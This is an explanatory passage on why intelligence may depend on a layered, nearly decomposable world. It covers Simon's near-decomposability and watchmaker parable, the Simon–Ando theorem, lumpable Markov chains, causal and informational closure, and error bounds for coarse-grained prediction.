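# Hierarchical structure in the environment as a precondition for prediction and intelligence

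## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on a layered world?

The physical world has structure at many scales. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, cells make up animals, and animals make up herds. Many of these scales have patterns that an observer can learn and use without knowing anything about the scale below. For example, people bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone had seen a cell. Some writers on artificial intelligence, cognitive science and physics think that intelligence depends on this fact. Anything that thinks is much smaller than the world around it, so it cannot keep track of every particle. It can cope only if a rough description of the world is enough to make predictions.

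Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe a broken vase in two ways. In the physically accurate version, kinetic energy turns into local stress on impact, the stress exceeds what the material can bear, and cracks spread through a network of countless molecules. In the other version, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Both are true, but the second is the one that helps someone who wants to keep the next vase intact, because it names things a person can act on (the cat, the shelf) and can be learned from one or two accidents. It also omits nearly everything that physically happened. The idea that intelligence depends on a layered world is about why this omission does so little harm.

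### The basic terms

Another of Lange and Kording's examples, marbles spilling across a floor, illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose there are a hundred marbles. The *microstate* is the full description at the finest level, in this case the position and velocity of every marble. On a flat floor that takes four numbers per marble, so 400 in all. (The choice of finest level depends on the problem; the molecules inside the marbles would be finer still.) A *macrostate* is a summary that many microstates share, such as "the pile is drifting slowly towards the door". A *coarse-graining* is the rule for getting from a microstate to a macrostate, for example "average the hundred velocities". It discards detail, so no one can recover the 400 numbers from the result.

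An *encapsulated regularity* is a pattern at one level that someone can state and use without knowing the level below. For example, a small child who has never heard of friction can rely on spilled marbles spreading out and then stopping. *Hierarchy* here means only that systems consist of subsystems, which consist of further subsystems, and doesn't imply that some parts command others. A bicycle has a drivetrain, the drivetrain has a chain, and the chain has links. A *bounded agent* is one with limited memory, computation and data, such as a person with a notebook or a robot with one processor. Lange and Kording contrast bounded agents, which include all real agents, with an "omniscient oracle".

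Two more terms come from probability theory. *Mutual information* measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. A reliable witness to the toss of a fair coin provides one bit about it, and a second, unrelated coin provides none. A *Markov chain* is a sequence in which the present state contains everything that the past could reveal about the next step:

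$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

In snakes and ladders, for example, where a player goes next depends only on their current square and the next roll of the die, not on how they reached that square.

### The argument, step by step

1. An agent is smaller than its world. It has less memory than a full record of the world would fill, and less computing power than it would take to run the world forward in every detail. It also observes only a sliver of what goes on.
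2. Tracking or simulating the world's microstate is therefore beyond its means.
3. To act intelligently, the agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, at least well enough to pick better ones over worse ones.
4. Those predictions have to run on summaries. A summary is only good for this if its future depends almost entirely on its own present value and hardly at all on the detail it omits. Otherwise the agent needs the detail after all, and step 2 rules that out.
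5. So any world in which bounded agents act intelligently must have summaries of this kind.

Counting states makes step 2 more definite. Suppose a full description of the world takes $n$ bits and the agent has $m$ bits of memory, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The world has $2^n$ possible states and the memory has $2^m$, so at least one memory state must represent $2^{n-m}$ or more different world states. If the memory is 100 bits too small, that is about $10^{30}$ world states. Whatever the agent remembers is therefore a coarse-graining of the world, even if nobody designed it to be. The only exception is a world that visits a small and orderly fraction of its possible states, which would itself be a regularity.

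The limit on data is a separate problem. Lange and Kording note that an agent cannot count on past states recurring exactly. Marbles may spill many times, for example, but never in exactly the same way. An agent that sorted its experience by microstate would therefore find every moment new and learn nothing from earlier ones.

Step 4 carries most of the weight, because summaries are cheap and good ones are not. Suppose someone counts the marbles rolling left and writes down only whether the number is odd or even. That is a perfectly legitimate macrostate, one bit long, and it is nearly useless for prediction: a single marble bouncing off a chair leg flips it, and only the microstate reveals when that will happen. The average velocity of the pile is much sturdier. One bounce off the same chair leg changes it by at most a fiftieth of that marble's speed. (Herbert Simon's term for a physical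 arrangement that makes averages dependable is *near-decomposability*, meaning strong interaction within subsystems and weak interaction between them.)

The "almost" in step 4 is needed because discarded detail sometimes changes what happens at the coarse level, which is called *leakage*. For example, a hairline crack can determine whether a vase survives a short fall, but the story about the cat leaves such cracks out. The argument still holds with some leakage, since an agent that predicts well most of the time does better than one that guesses.

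### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The world has structure" can mean several things, and evidence for a weak reading is not evidence for a strong one.

In its weakest form, the claim is that intelligence depends on the world having some regularity, meaning that some rule describes the world more briefly than a list of everything that happens. Regularity alone may not help an agent, because the output of a good cipher follows a short, exact rule but still looks like noise at any level of detail to anyone without the key.

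A stronger claim is that the world has coarse levels, each of which an agent can predict using only facts about that level. Gas in a sealed flask is the textbook example. When the gas is heated, its pressure rises by an amount that can be predicted without tracking any molecule. But the flask has only two levels, molecules and gas, and a world could also have only two.

The strongest claim is that the levels are also nested, so that each coarse description depends on a finer one through several layers, as with organs, cells and molecules.

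The five steps above lead to the claim about predictable coarse levels. They do not require more than one good level of summary, so the claim that levels are also nested needs a further argument.

### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary for the nested picture comes from the writer Arthur Koestler, who introduced the word *holon* in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). It combines the Greek *holos*, "whole", with the ending *-on*, which suggests a particle. *Free Will in a Hierarchic Context* describes an organism as a many-levelled hierarchy of "semi-autonomous" sub-wholes. Each holon governs itself in some respects and depends on a larger whole in others, as a heart keeps its own rhythm but needs the lungs. Koestler was writing about living things, not about what a mind requires of its surroundings, but "semi-autonomous" is close to the condition in step 4. If a part runs largely by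 its own rules, an observer can predict a good deal about it without knowing its inner workings.

Yudkowsky (2002) makes the step from there to intelligence explicit in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Most of the paper is about the layers of a mind (code, senses, concepts, thoughts, deliberation), but one passage is about the world. Yudkowsky writes that regularities do not occur in isolation. Some are simpler and some more complex, and they combine with and resemble one another, so together they form an "ecology". Yudkowsky claims that this fact about "our low-entropy universe" makes intelligence possible at all, and also allows it to evolve, to learn, and to run on a feasible amount of computation. "Low-entropy" means, roughly, far more orderly than a random arrangement of the same parts.

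Yudkowsky's most concrete cases come from vision. The light-sensitive cells of the retina would work on any image, including pure static. The next stage of processing compares each spot with its surroundings, which is a useful way to compress an image only if the scene is orderly.

Colour is an even better example because the variation has been measured. In principle, daylight could vary independently at every wavelength, and describing it would take an unlimited number of quantities. Yudkowsky cites measurements of 622 natural light spectra, taken in widely varying weather and at different times of day, in which three quantities described the variation: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. The human eye also has three kinds of colour receptor. The psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation, which Yudkowsky adopts, is that an eye needs exactly three to correct for the lighting and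 see an object as the same colour at noon and at sunset. This is good evidence that a very short summary can capture something that looked extremely complicated. However, it supports only the weakest of the three claims, because a compact description of daylight is not yet a level whose present state can be used to predict its future.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for nesting on how learning works. In his example, a learner must work out which object opens a lock, and the right answer alternates between red and green. No single colour is shared by all the right answers, but a learner who already has the concepts "red" and "green" can notice the alternation. Each regularity, once learned, can help reveal the next. On this view, a learner could not get started in a world that had intricate regularities but no simple ones leading up to them. Yudkowsky also allows for exceptions, writing that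 the universe has "category structure, but not perfect category structure". Even if one kind of event usually leads to a second, and the second usually leads to a third, a particular case of the first may not lead to the third, so a planner has to watch for exceptions.

The same vocabulary appears that October in a mailing-list dispute about the limits of human understanding. Lee Corbin had maintained that a person with enough paper and patience could grasp anything a superintelligence could, provided the ideas were "chunkable", meaning that the person could bundle them into units and handle each unit as one thing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence*, replied that systems which break down into human-sized chunks are a "tiny subset" of those with "chunkable regularity, holonic structure, and compressible combinatorial complexity". His reply implies that whether a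 summary is usable depends on the agent's capacity as well as on the world, since a pattern might compress a system enormously and still be too big for a person to grasp. The dispute itself was not about what the world must be like for minds to exist.

Another participant, Charles Hixson, objected that practically everything above the elementary particles is both a whole and a part, and asked what a special word for this adds. Yudkowsky answered that the word is a quicker way to refer to elements forming systems and systems decomposing into elements, and that being true of a great many processes "does not make it an unimportant truth". That is a fair answer, but Hixson's objection has some force, because nearly everything has parts and belongs to something larger, including many things that nobody can predict. Step 4 requires wholes whose behaviour one can predict without examining their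 parts. The short definition Yudkowsky gave Hixson leaves out this condition, which Koestler's term "semi-autonomous" includes.

In a May 2020 blog post, the physicist Bartosz Milewski made a similar argument. He argues that understanding something means building a model of it, that a model is useful only if it is smaller than the thing it models, and that a smaller model is possible only if the thing is compressible. Brains are so small compared with the universe that they can model only the part near them in space, time and scale, which works if that part is more or less separable from the rest. About 35 orders of magnitude lie between human beings and the Planck length, where current models of spacetime break down, and the scales at which the world can be neatly separated into parts may be a thin layer within that range.

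To consider life outside the layer, Milewski imagines a "quarkling", a creature at the scale of a proton. Quarks cannot be separated from one another as the parts of an atom can, and the three quarks that nominally make up a proton account for about one per cent of its mass. Milewski attributes the rest to gluons and pairs of quarks and antiquarks. A quarkling could not distinguish itself from its surroundings or build a model good enough to compete with other quarklings, so evolution would never start. This argument rests on an intuition about physics at that scale, not on a calculation. But it extends the claim about brains to life in general, since Milewski holds that even a virus carries a model of its environment, in the form of genetically encoded tricks for entering a cell. It also suggests that the world looks so separable to human beings because creatures able to ask why it does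 can arise only in a separable world.

Lange and Kording list hierarchical structure as one of eleven features of the environment in which people live and act. Somebody deciding where to have lunch thinks about places and routes and ignores the muscle movements in each step. The decision may be part of a longer plan about diet and exercise, and it may also depend on a detail such as whether the person is wearing comfortable shoes. Explanations also move between levels. Gears explain how a bicycle moves, chain links pushing on sprockets explain the gears, and the properties of the metal explain the links. People use many scales at once and shift between them as the task requires.

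Lange and Kording argue that a mind has to group objects and events together because it can attend to only a limited number of things at a time. They expect the same of any computing system with limited resources that models a complex world, and they call this grouping a useful adaptation. Yudkowsky and Milewski make a stronger claim, that there would be no intelligence (or, for Milewski, no life) without the structure that makes such grouping work. A capable agent in a world without levels would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, but it would not refute Lange and Kording's account of human thinking.

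## How can weak links between parts make a system predictable from averages?

Step 4 of the argument needs summaries whose future depends almost entirely on their own present value. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a kind of system that has them. In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon looks for this property in watches, cells, firms and Alexander the Great's empire, and draws two consequences from it. Over a short period, each group behaves almost as if the others were not there. Over a long period, the groups affect one another only through aggregates, so a neighbouring group's effect depends on its average or total, not on how that total divides among its members.

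In *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, Egidi and Marengo separate three senses in which links within a group can be "strong": parts in the same group may have larger effects on one another, or faster effects, or each may affect more of its neighbours. In Simon's main example, larger effects and faster effects amount to the same thing, because heat flows faster through a thinner wall.

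### A building with four thermometers

The example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

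A small version with numbers shows why. Take two rooms with two cubicles each, and call the temperatures $a_1, a_2$ in one room and $b_1, b_2$ in the other. Heat flows between two cubicles in proportion to their difference in temperature. The coefficient is 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour for each pair of cubicles in different rooms. For the first cubicle:

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = (a_2 - a_1) + 0.01(b_1 - a_1) + 0.01(b_2 - a_1)$$

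The equation for $a_2$ is the same with $a_1$ and $a_2$ swapped. Subtracting one from the other removes the other room entirely:

$$\frac{d(a_1 - a_2)}{dt} = -2.02\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

Averaging them instead removes the large terms, because heat that leaves one cubicle through the partition arrives in the other. With $A$ and $B$ for the two room averages:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.02\,(B - A) \qquad \frac{d(A - B)}{dt} = -0.04\,(A - B)$$

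A temperature difference within a room therefore halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms halves about every 17 hours. Suppose the first room starts with cubicles at 26 and 14 degrees, and the second with cubicles at 14 and 6.

| Hours elapsed | Gap within first room | Gap within second room | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 9.61 |
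| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 8.87 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.83 |
| 72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

After three hours, one thermometer per room gives every temperature in the building to within a few hundredths of a degree, and those two readings are enough to forecast the next three days. This depends on the difference between the two rates. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, both rates would be 4, and the whole building would reach an even temperature as fast as each room did. There would be no period when each room had an even temperature but the two rooms still differed.

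The averages in this building follow an exact rule of their own because every cubicle has the same links to the room next door. Real buildings are less regular. Suppose that only $a_2$ and $b_1$ touch across the wall, with a coefficient of 0.04, so that the rooms have the same total link as before. The averages alone no longer determine what happens next, because it also matters which cubicle in a room is the warm one, but the effect is small. The gap between the rooms eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.0392 instead of 0.04. After a day the true gap is 3.98 degrees, and a forecast from the starting averages gives 3.83.

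### The theorem behind the example

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved that linear systems of this kind behave this way in general. (Later writers call the result the Simon–Ando theorem.) Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate it for a Markov chain whose states fall into two groups. The matrix $P$ lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and $\tilde{P}$ is a nearby matrix with no movement between the groups:

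$$P = \begin{pmatrix} P_{11} & P_{12} \\ P_{21} & P_{22} \end{pmatrix} \qquad \tilde{P} = \begin{pmatrix} \tilde{P}_{11} & 0 \\ 0 & \tilde{P}_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

Pick any error $\epsilon$ that seems tolerable. If $P$ is close enough to $\tilde{P}$, there is a time $T$ for which the following hold:

- Until $T$, a calculation that ignores all movement between the groups gives the full state to within $\epsilon$.
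- At all times, and in particular after $T$, a two-by-two matrix predicts the total probability in each group to within $\epsilon$.
- After $T$, anyone who knows the totals can reconstruct the full state to within $\epsilon$, because each group's total divides among its members in nearly fixed proportions.

Once enough time has passed, the average here reveals the detail, unlike the average velocity of the spilled marbles. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes how the rows of the matrix within each group become identical as the chain runs, so the starting state no longer affects where in the group the system is likely to be. The groups come into balance with one another only after that.

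The parts of a system can be studied separately at some times and replaced by their averages at others, and these periods only partly overlap. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues divide the process into stages in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. In the building's first hour or so, someone could study each room without looking at the other, but not yet replace it by its average. After that, both simplifications work for a while. By a day later, each room's average is still enough to describe it, but predicting either room also requires knowing the other's average.

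A good approximation requires more than weak links between groups. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the error depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on the groups themselves, including how close each is to separating into smaller groups. For example, a single thermometer would poorly represent a room divided by a heavy curtain, however thick its outer walls, because the two sides could be at different temperatures.

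The same reasoning extends to groups within groups. Yu and colleagues built a random network of 256 nodes, with dense clusters of 16 inside looser clusters of 64, and followed a walker moving along its links at random. They scored each group of nodes by averaging two quantities: the chance that a walker starting in the group had not yet left, and how little the position of a walker that stayed depended on where it started. Over very short times, the best-scoring group was a single node. Over longer times, it was the cluster of 16, then the cluster of 64, then the whole network. The right level of summary in a nested system therefore depends on how far ahead someone wants to predict. Because Yu and colleagues built the nesting into the network, the result is not evidence that the world is nested, but it does show how nesting would help with prediction if the world had it.

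### Why such systems might be common

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among those that are thinkable, and the stricter the standard of approximation, the fewer there are. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the link between each pair of four cubicles is strong or weak. Three of the 64 possible patterns produce two rooms of two, with strong links within each room and weak links between them. With a hundred cubicles and ten rooms of ten, the share falls below one in $10^{1400}$.

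Yet Simon thought that in nature the rare case is the system in which everything affects everything else about equally. Breaking the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together takes roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond, which often joins one molecule to another, takes about 10. The price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages, although Simon noted that consumer spending has strong links to most of the economy and needs separate treatment. Simon called the general idea the "empty world hypothesis": most things are only weakly connected with most other things. (Simon also allowed that systems without hierarchy may simply escape our notice.)

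Saltzer's notes for an MIT course, *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper (1996), list some possible exceptions. One is the weather, which meteorologists model hierarchically because that makes the model tractable, "not because it is a good model". Another is a chart of who knows whom across the Earth, though Simon had used a similar chart as an example of hierarchy.

Nearly decomposable systems are rare among possible systems but common among real ones. Simon's explanation is that complex systems form much faster when there are stable intermediate forms along the way. He illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so an interruption destroys all his work on that watch. Hora makes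 stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assembly jobs, and an interruption destroys only his work on the current job.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. The calculation is wrong, as the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out, and Saltzer's notes give a correct method. Let $E_n$ be the expected number of parts a watchmaker adds before $n$ in a row go in without interruption. To get there, the watchmaker must first get $n-1$ in a row and then add one more, and with probability $p$ that last step fails and the work starts again. So

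$$E_n = \frac{E_{n-1} + 1}{1-p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus adds 2,316,257 parts per finished watch. Hora adds about 10.57 parts for each ten-part job, or 1,174 for all 111 jobs. The ratio of Tempus's total to Hora's is 1,973, about half of Simon's figure. Simon in effect counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when the phone rings, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts.

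The error doesn't affect Simon's point, but the size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often work is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is one in a thousand per part, the same formula makes Hora only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, because joining the subassemblies adds 110 steps. The story supports the idea that stable intermediate forms matter enormously when assembly is likely to be interrupted. Simon thought this was the usual situation in the history of life and matter, where parts come together by chance and mostly drift apart again, and he concluded that hierarchies are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve". He did not take the numbers seriously as estimates for biology.

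The story also doesn't explain why parts would interact weakly once they are together, which the theorem requires. It explains why complex things would have parts within parts, but the gears in Hora's finished watch could still all drive one another.

In a second example, which comes closer to filling the gap, a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. That makes $100^{10}$ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each and 500 in total. Simon thought the safe might exaggerate how much trial and error evolution avoids, and that the watchmakers understate it. The search is shorter only because each dial's click doesn't depend on the other dials. If the right setting for the third dial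 changed whenever someone moved the seventh, the burglar would learn very little from a click.

Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, argued that under the usual conditions of mutation and selection, organisms gain fitness more quickly if interactions within their components are much faster than interactions between them. This would explain why all multicelled organisms seem to have this property. The reason may be that when a change to one organ leaves the others mostly unaffected, selection can act on that change separately, much as a safe is easier to open if each dial can be tested on its own.

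A problem solver can also be wrong to assume that parts are independent. Egidi and Marengo argue that people with limited ability to calculate have to split hard problems into pieces and treat the pieces as separate. In doing so, people almost inevitably ignore some real connections, which leads to systematic mistakes.

### When a weak link matters

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, praised its account of hierarchy but called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and Simon hoped these were the less important ones. Cilliers argued that they are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way, and suggested thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable.

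The theorem resolves this objection for linear systems. Effects in a linear system are proportional to their causes, so a weak enough link has a small effect in the short run. In the long run, its effect shows up in the averages, where an observer can track it. Some nonlinear systems behave similarly. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) obtained comparable long-run results for one class of nonlinear equations from a model of prices. Many nonlinear systems are also almost linear near a stable equilibrium.

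Yu and colleagues tried this on a standard nonlinear model of a power grid, with three identical regions connected by a few lines. They used a linear approximation to find the groups, then simulated the full equations. When they collapsed one region into a single point, the rest of the grid behaved almost as before, but the simulation became very inaccurate when they instead collapsed everything on one side of an arbitrary boundary. This is encouraging, though the parts of each region started the simulation in step with one another, which is when an average works best.

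Cilliers's objection still holds wherever a small cause can have a large effect. For example, a faulty heater in the second room of the four-cubicle building might switch on permanently if the room reaches 14.99 degrees. Without the heater, both rooms would settle at 15. A difference of a hundredth of a degree then determines whether the heater comes on, even though the wall between the rooms is as thick as before. The theorem assumes fixed coefficients and effects proportional to their causes, so it doesn't cover this heater or someone opening a door between the rooms.

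Evolution is a less artificial case. Shpak and colleagues asked when an evolving population would settle quickly around nearby peaks of fitness and drift only slowly between them, as the theorem describes. They found that this could happen under a wide range of conditions if the mutation rate was low enough, but it seemed unlikely with genetic recombination, which can produce offspring quite unlike either parent in one generation.

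A bounded agent also has difficulty finding the groups. How weak the links must be depends on every coefficient inside every group, so checking the theorem's condition requires full knowledge of the system, which such an agent lacks. The theorem also requires each part to belong to exactly one group, and Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect this in a large, irregular network. Their version drops both requirements. It scores one group at a time, using only the links that start inside it, and the error from replacing the group with a single state shrinks as the score approaches 1. Groups may overlap, and some parts may belong to none. When Yu and colleagues applied the method to a network of word associations, they found that "nature" belonged to five groups.

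## When does a coarse description contain all that is needed to predict itself?

The Simon–Ando theorem is about approximations, but there is also an exact test of whether a summary is enough to predict its own future. A system can pass it even if its groups interact strongly. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the test for Markov chains, and Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) restate it in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*. A chain is *lumpable* for a given grouping of its states if the record of which group it is in at each step is also a Markov chain, whatever state it starts in. This happens exactly when, within every group, all the states have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups, though they can differ in every other way.

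### Merging two states out of three

Suppose a system has three states, A1, A2 and B, and an observer can't tell A1 from A2. Each row gives the probabilities for the next step.

| Present state | Next is A1 | Next is A2 | Next is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A1 and A2 each tend to persist, but both lead to B with probability 0.3. The merged state A therefore leads to B with that same probability, and B leads back to A with probability 0.4. These probabilities give the merged description its own rule, so being able to tell A1 from A2 would not improve the observer's forecast of the next letter.

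If the row for A2 is changed to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the chance of moving from A to B becomes 0.3 from A1 and 0.5 from A2, and an observer who sees only the letter A can't tell which applies. The observer can partly make up for this by remembering how long the system has been in A. B leads to A1 and A2 equally often, so just after an arrival from B the chance of going back is 0.4. It drops to 0.367 after a second step in A and 0.353 after a third, and keeps falling towards 0.344, because a long stay suggests that the system is in A1, which is harder to leave. The record of letters is therefore no longer a Markov chain, since earlier letters help to predict the next one even when the current one is known. Even the full record can't show for certain whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.5.

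Most groupings fail the test, as Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *Software in the natural world*. Whether one passes depends on both the grouping and the system's dynamics. Atay and colleagues therefore distinguish a *scale*, which is just a resolution of measurement, from a *level*, which has its own rule. At a level, running the full system forward and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and running the summary forward.

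### Grouping pasts by what they predict

Some summaries are predictable from their own past but not from their present alone. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a cycle of four states, which works like the seasons. Suppose someone records only whether each season is cold (autumn or winter) or warm (spring or summer). A single "cold" doesn't determine the next entry, but two colds in a row mean that warm is next, and a cold after a warm means that another cold is next. The grouping fails Kemeny and Snell's test, but knowing the exact season wouldn't improve a forecast based on the last two entries.

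Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store and use information about their past, has a general way to handle such cases. It treats two pasts as equivalent if they give the same forecast for every possible future:

$$\text{past}_1 \sim \text{past}_2 \quad \text{if} \quad P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2) \text{ for all futures}$$

Each group of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine) of the process. It is the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past does. The record of cold and warm seasons has four causal states, one for each possible combination of the last two entries.

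In the original three-state example, the record of As and Bs has two causal states, A and B. In the altered example, it has infinitely many, because every length of stay in A gives a slightly different forecast, while the full system has only three. A poor coarse-graining can therefore make a system harder to model exactly, even though it leaves less to describe. In practice, an observer could treat all long stays in A as the same and lose very little accuracy, since their forecasts are almost equal.

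### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use these machines to define what it means for a coarse process to be self-contained. Call the microscopic process $X$ and the macroscopic one $Z$. The ε-machine of $Z$ groups the pasts of $Z$ by their forecasts for $Z$. A second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying"), groups the pasts of $X$ by their forecasts for $Z$, so it contains exactly those fine distinctions that matter at the coarse level. There are then three conditions that $Z$ might meet:

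- **Informational closure:** once the macroscopic past is known, the microscopic past provides no further information about the macroscopic future. With arrows for past and future, $I(\overrightarrow{Z}; \overleftarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{Z}) = 0$.
- **Causal closure:** the states of the two machines match one to one, so every distinction that affects the future of $Z$ is visible in $Z$.
- **Computational closure:** merging states of the ε-machine of $X$ produces the ε-machine of $Z$.

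Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. This is slightly surprising, because equal predictive power sounds like a weaker requirement than matching machinery. For summaries that depend only on the present microstate, either one implies computational closure, but the converse is false.

A coarse description can be computationally closed without being informationally closed, as an example with four states shows. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, states 2 and 4 always lead to B, and the two members of the next group are equally likely. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of letters looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state. Merging all the states of the microstates' ε-machine gives this single state, so the record is computationally closed.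 But someone who knows the microstate can predict the next letter with certainty, so the record falls short of informational closure by one bit per step.

An observer who saw only the letters could never discover this, however long the record. A less extreme leak may be detectable from the record. Atay and colleagues prove that if a coarse record's past improves on the forecast from its present, then knowing the present microstate must improve it at least as much. Memory in the record is therefore a sign that the present summary omits information useful for prediction, as in the altered three-state example. A record without memory may still omit such information, as the coin tosses show.

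A closed summary can also be useless. A description is perfectly closed if it gives every state of the world the same label, or if it records pure noise that nothing could help to predict. Rosas and colleagues count such cases as trivial because the ε-machine for each has only one state. The odd-or-even count was a poor summary of the spilled marbles, but it is closed and informative in one cellular automaton where it never changes. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs summaries that are both nearly closed and informative about something that matters to the agent.

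### The comparison with software

When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues propose to treat any causally closed process as software in this sense, with the microscopic process as its hardware. They accept that closure is clearly necessary for software and explore what follows if it is also sufficient.

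It is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in it. At a causally closed level, a creature that can act only on coarse quantities is at no disadvantage, because setting the macroscopic variable gives as much control over that variable's future as setting the fine details would. This holds only if $X$ fully describes the system. If some causes lie outside $X$, closure is established only for prediction, and the causal interpretation is a best guess.

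In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, a container has two connected chambers and $n$ molecules. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability $q$ and otherwise stays. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion microstates, because each molecule could be in either chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber, $z$, has only 41 possible values. It falls by one with probability $qz/n$, rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$, and otherwise stays the same. None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are on the left, so the count is causally closed and can be simulated exactly without tracking individual molecules.

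Another case study has several closed levels, one inside another. A walker moves at random around a network of communities, where all links inside communities have the same strength and all links between communities share a weaker one. Rosas and colleagues show that the walker's community is a closed description, because the chance of moving to any other community is the same from every node in the present one. If some communities are the same size, the size of the present community is a still coarser closed description. For example, with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the walker's position has 80 possible values at the finest level, five at the next and two at the coarsest.

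The closure in this network is exact because every node in a community has the same links to the outside. The four-cubicle building had the same symmetry. With this symmetry, closure would be just as exact if the links between communities were strong. Weak links help when the symmetry is imperfect, because they limit the effect of differences between members. Both case studies are models with the symmetry built in, so they show what closure would look like in nature but not how often it occurs.

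### How errors grow when closure is only approximate

In the altered three-state example, knowing the microstate reduces uncertainty about the next letter by only about 0.015 of 0.96 bits on average. That difference is very small for a single step, but an agent that plans ahead has to chain many steps together.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove a limit on the damage. They use the small model to forecast the groups, spread each group's probability over its members in fixed proportions, and compare the result with the true distribution. The error is the sum of the differences over all the states, and it can never exceed 2. If $\eta$ is the most error that a single step can introduce, then after $k$ steps

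$$\text{error}_k \le \text{error}_0 + k\,\eta$$

The limit on the error grows linearly with the number of steps, because running two probability distributions forward under the same Markov chain never moves them further apart. Each step therefore adds at most $\eta$ to the existing error.

In the altered example, suppose the small model treats A1 and A2 as equally likely whenever the system is in A. Then $\eta$ is 0.2, and A leads to B with probability 0.4. When the system starts in B, the forecasts compare with the truth as follows.

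| Steps ahead | True chance of A | Forecast chance of A | Error over all three states | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.128 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 2.0 |

After ten steps the guarantee is useless, because no error could be larger than 2 anyway. But the actual error has almost stopped growing, because the system's state soon depends very little on where it started. Most of the error is in the split between A1 and A2, which doesn't matter to the observer of letters. The forecast of A itself is off by less than 0.02.

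Michel and Siegle show that their limit is tight in general, so an agent can't count on doing better than it. To predict ten times as far ahead with the same guarantee, the agent needs a summary that leaks a tenth as much per step.

### Can a coarse description be better than a fine one?

Under all of these tests, a summary can at best match the full description. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a macroscopic description can do better if the question is about causes. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*. The argument uses *effective information*, which is measured by putting the system into each of its states equally often and calculating the mutual information between the chosen state and the state that follows.

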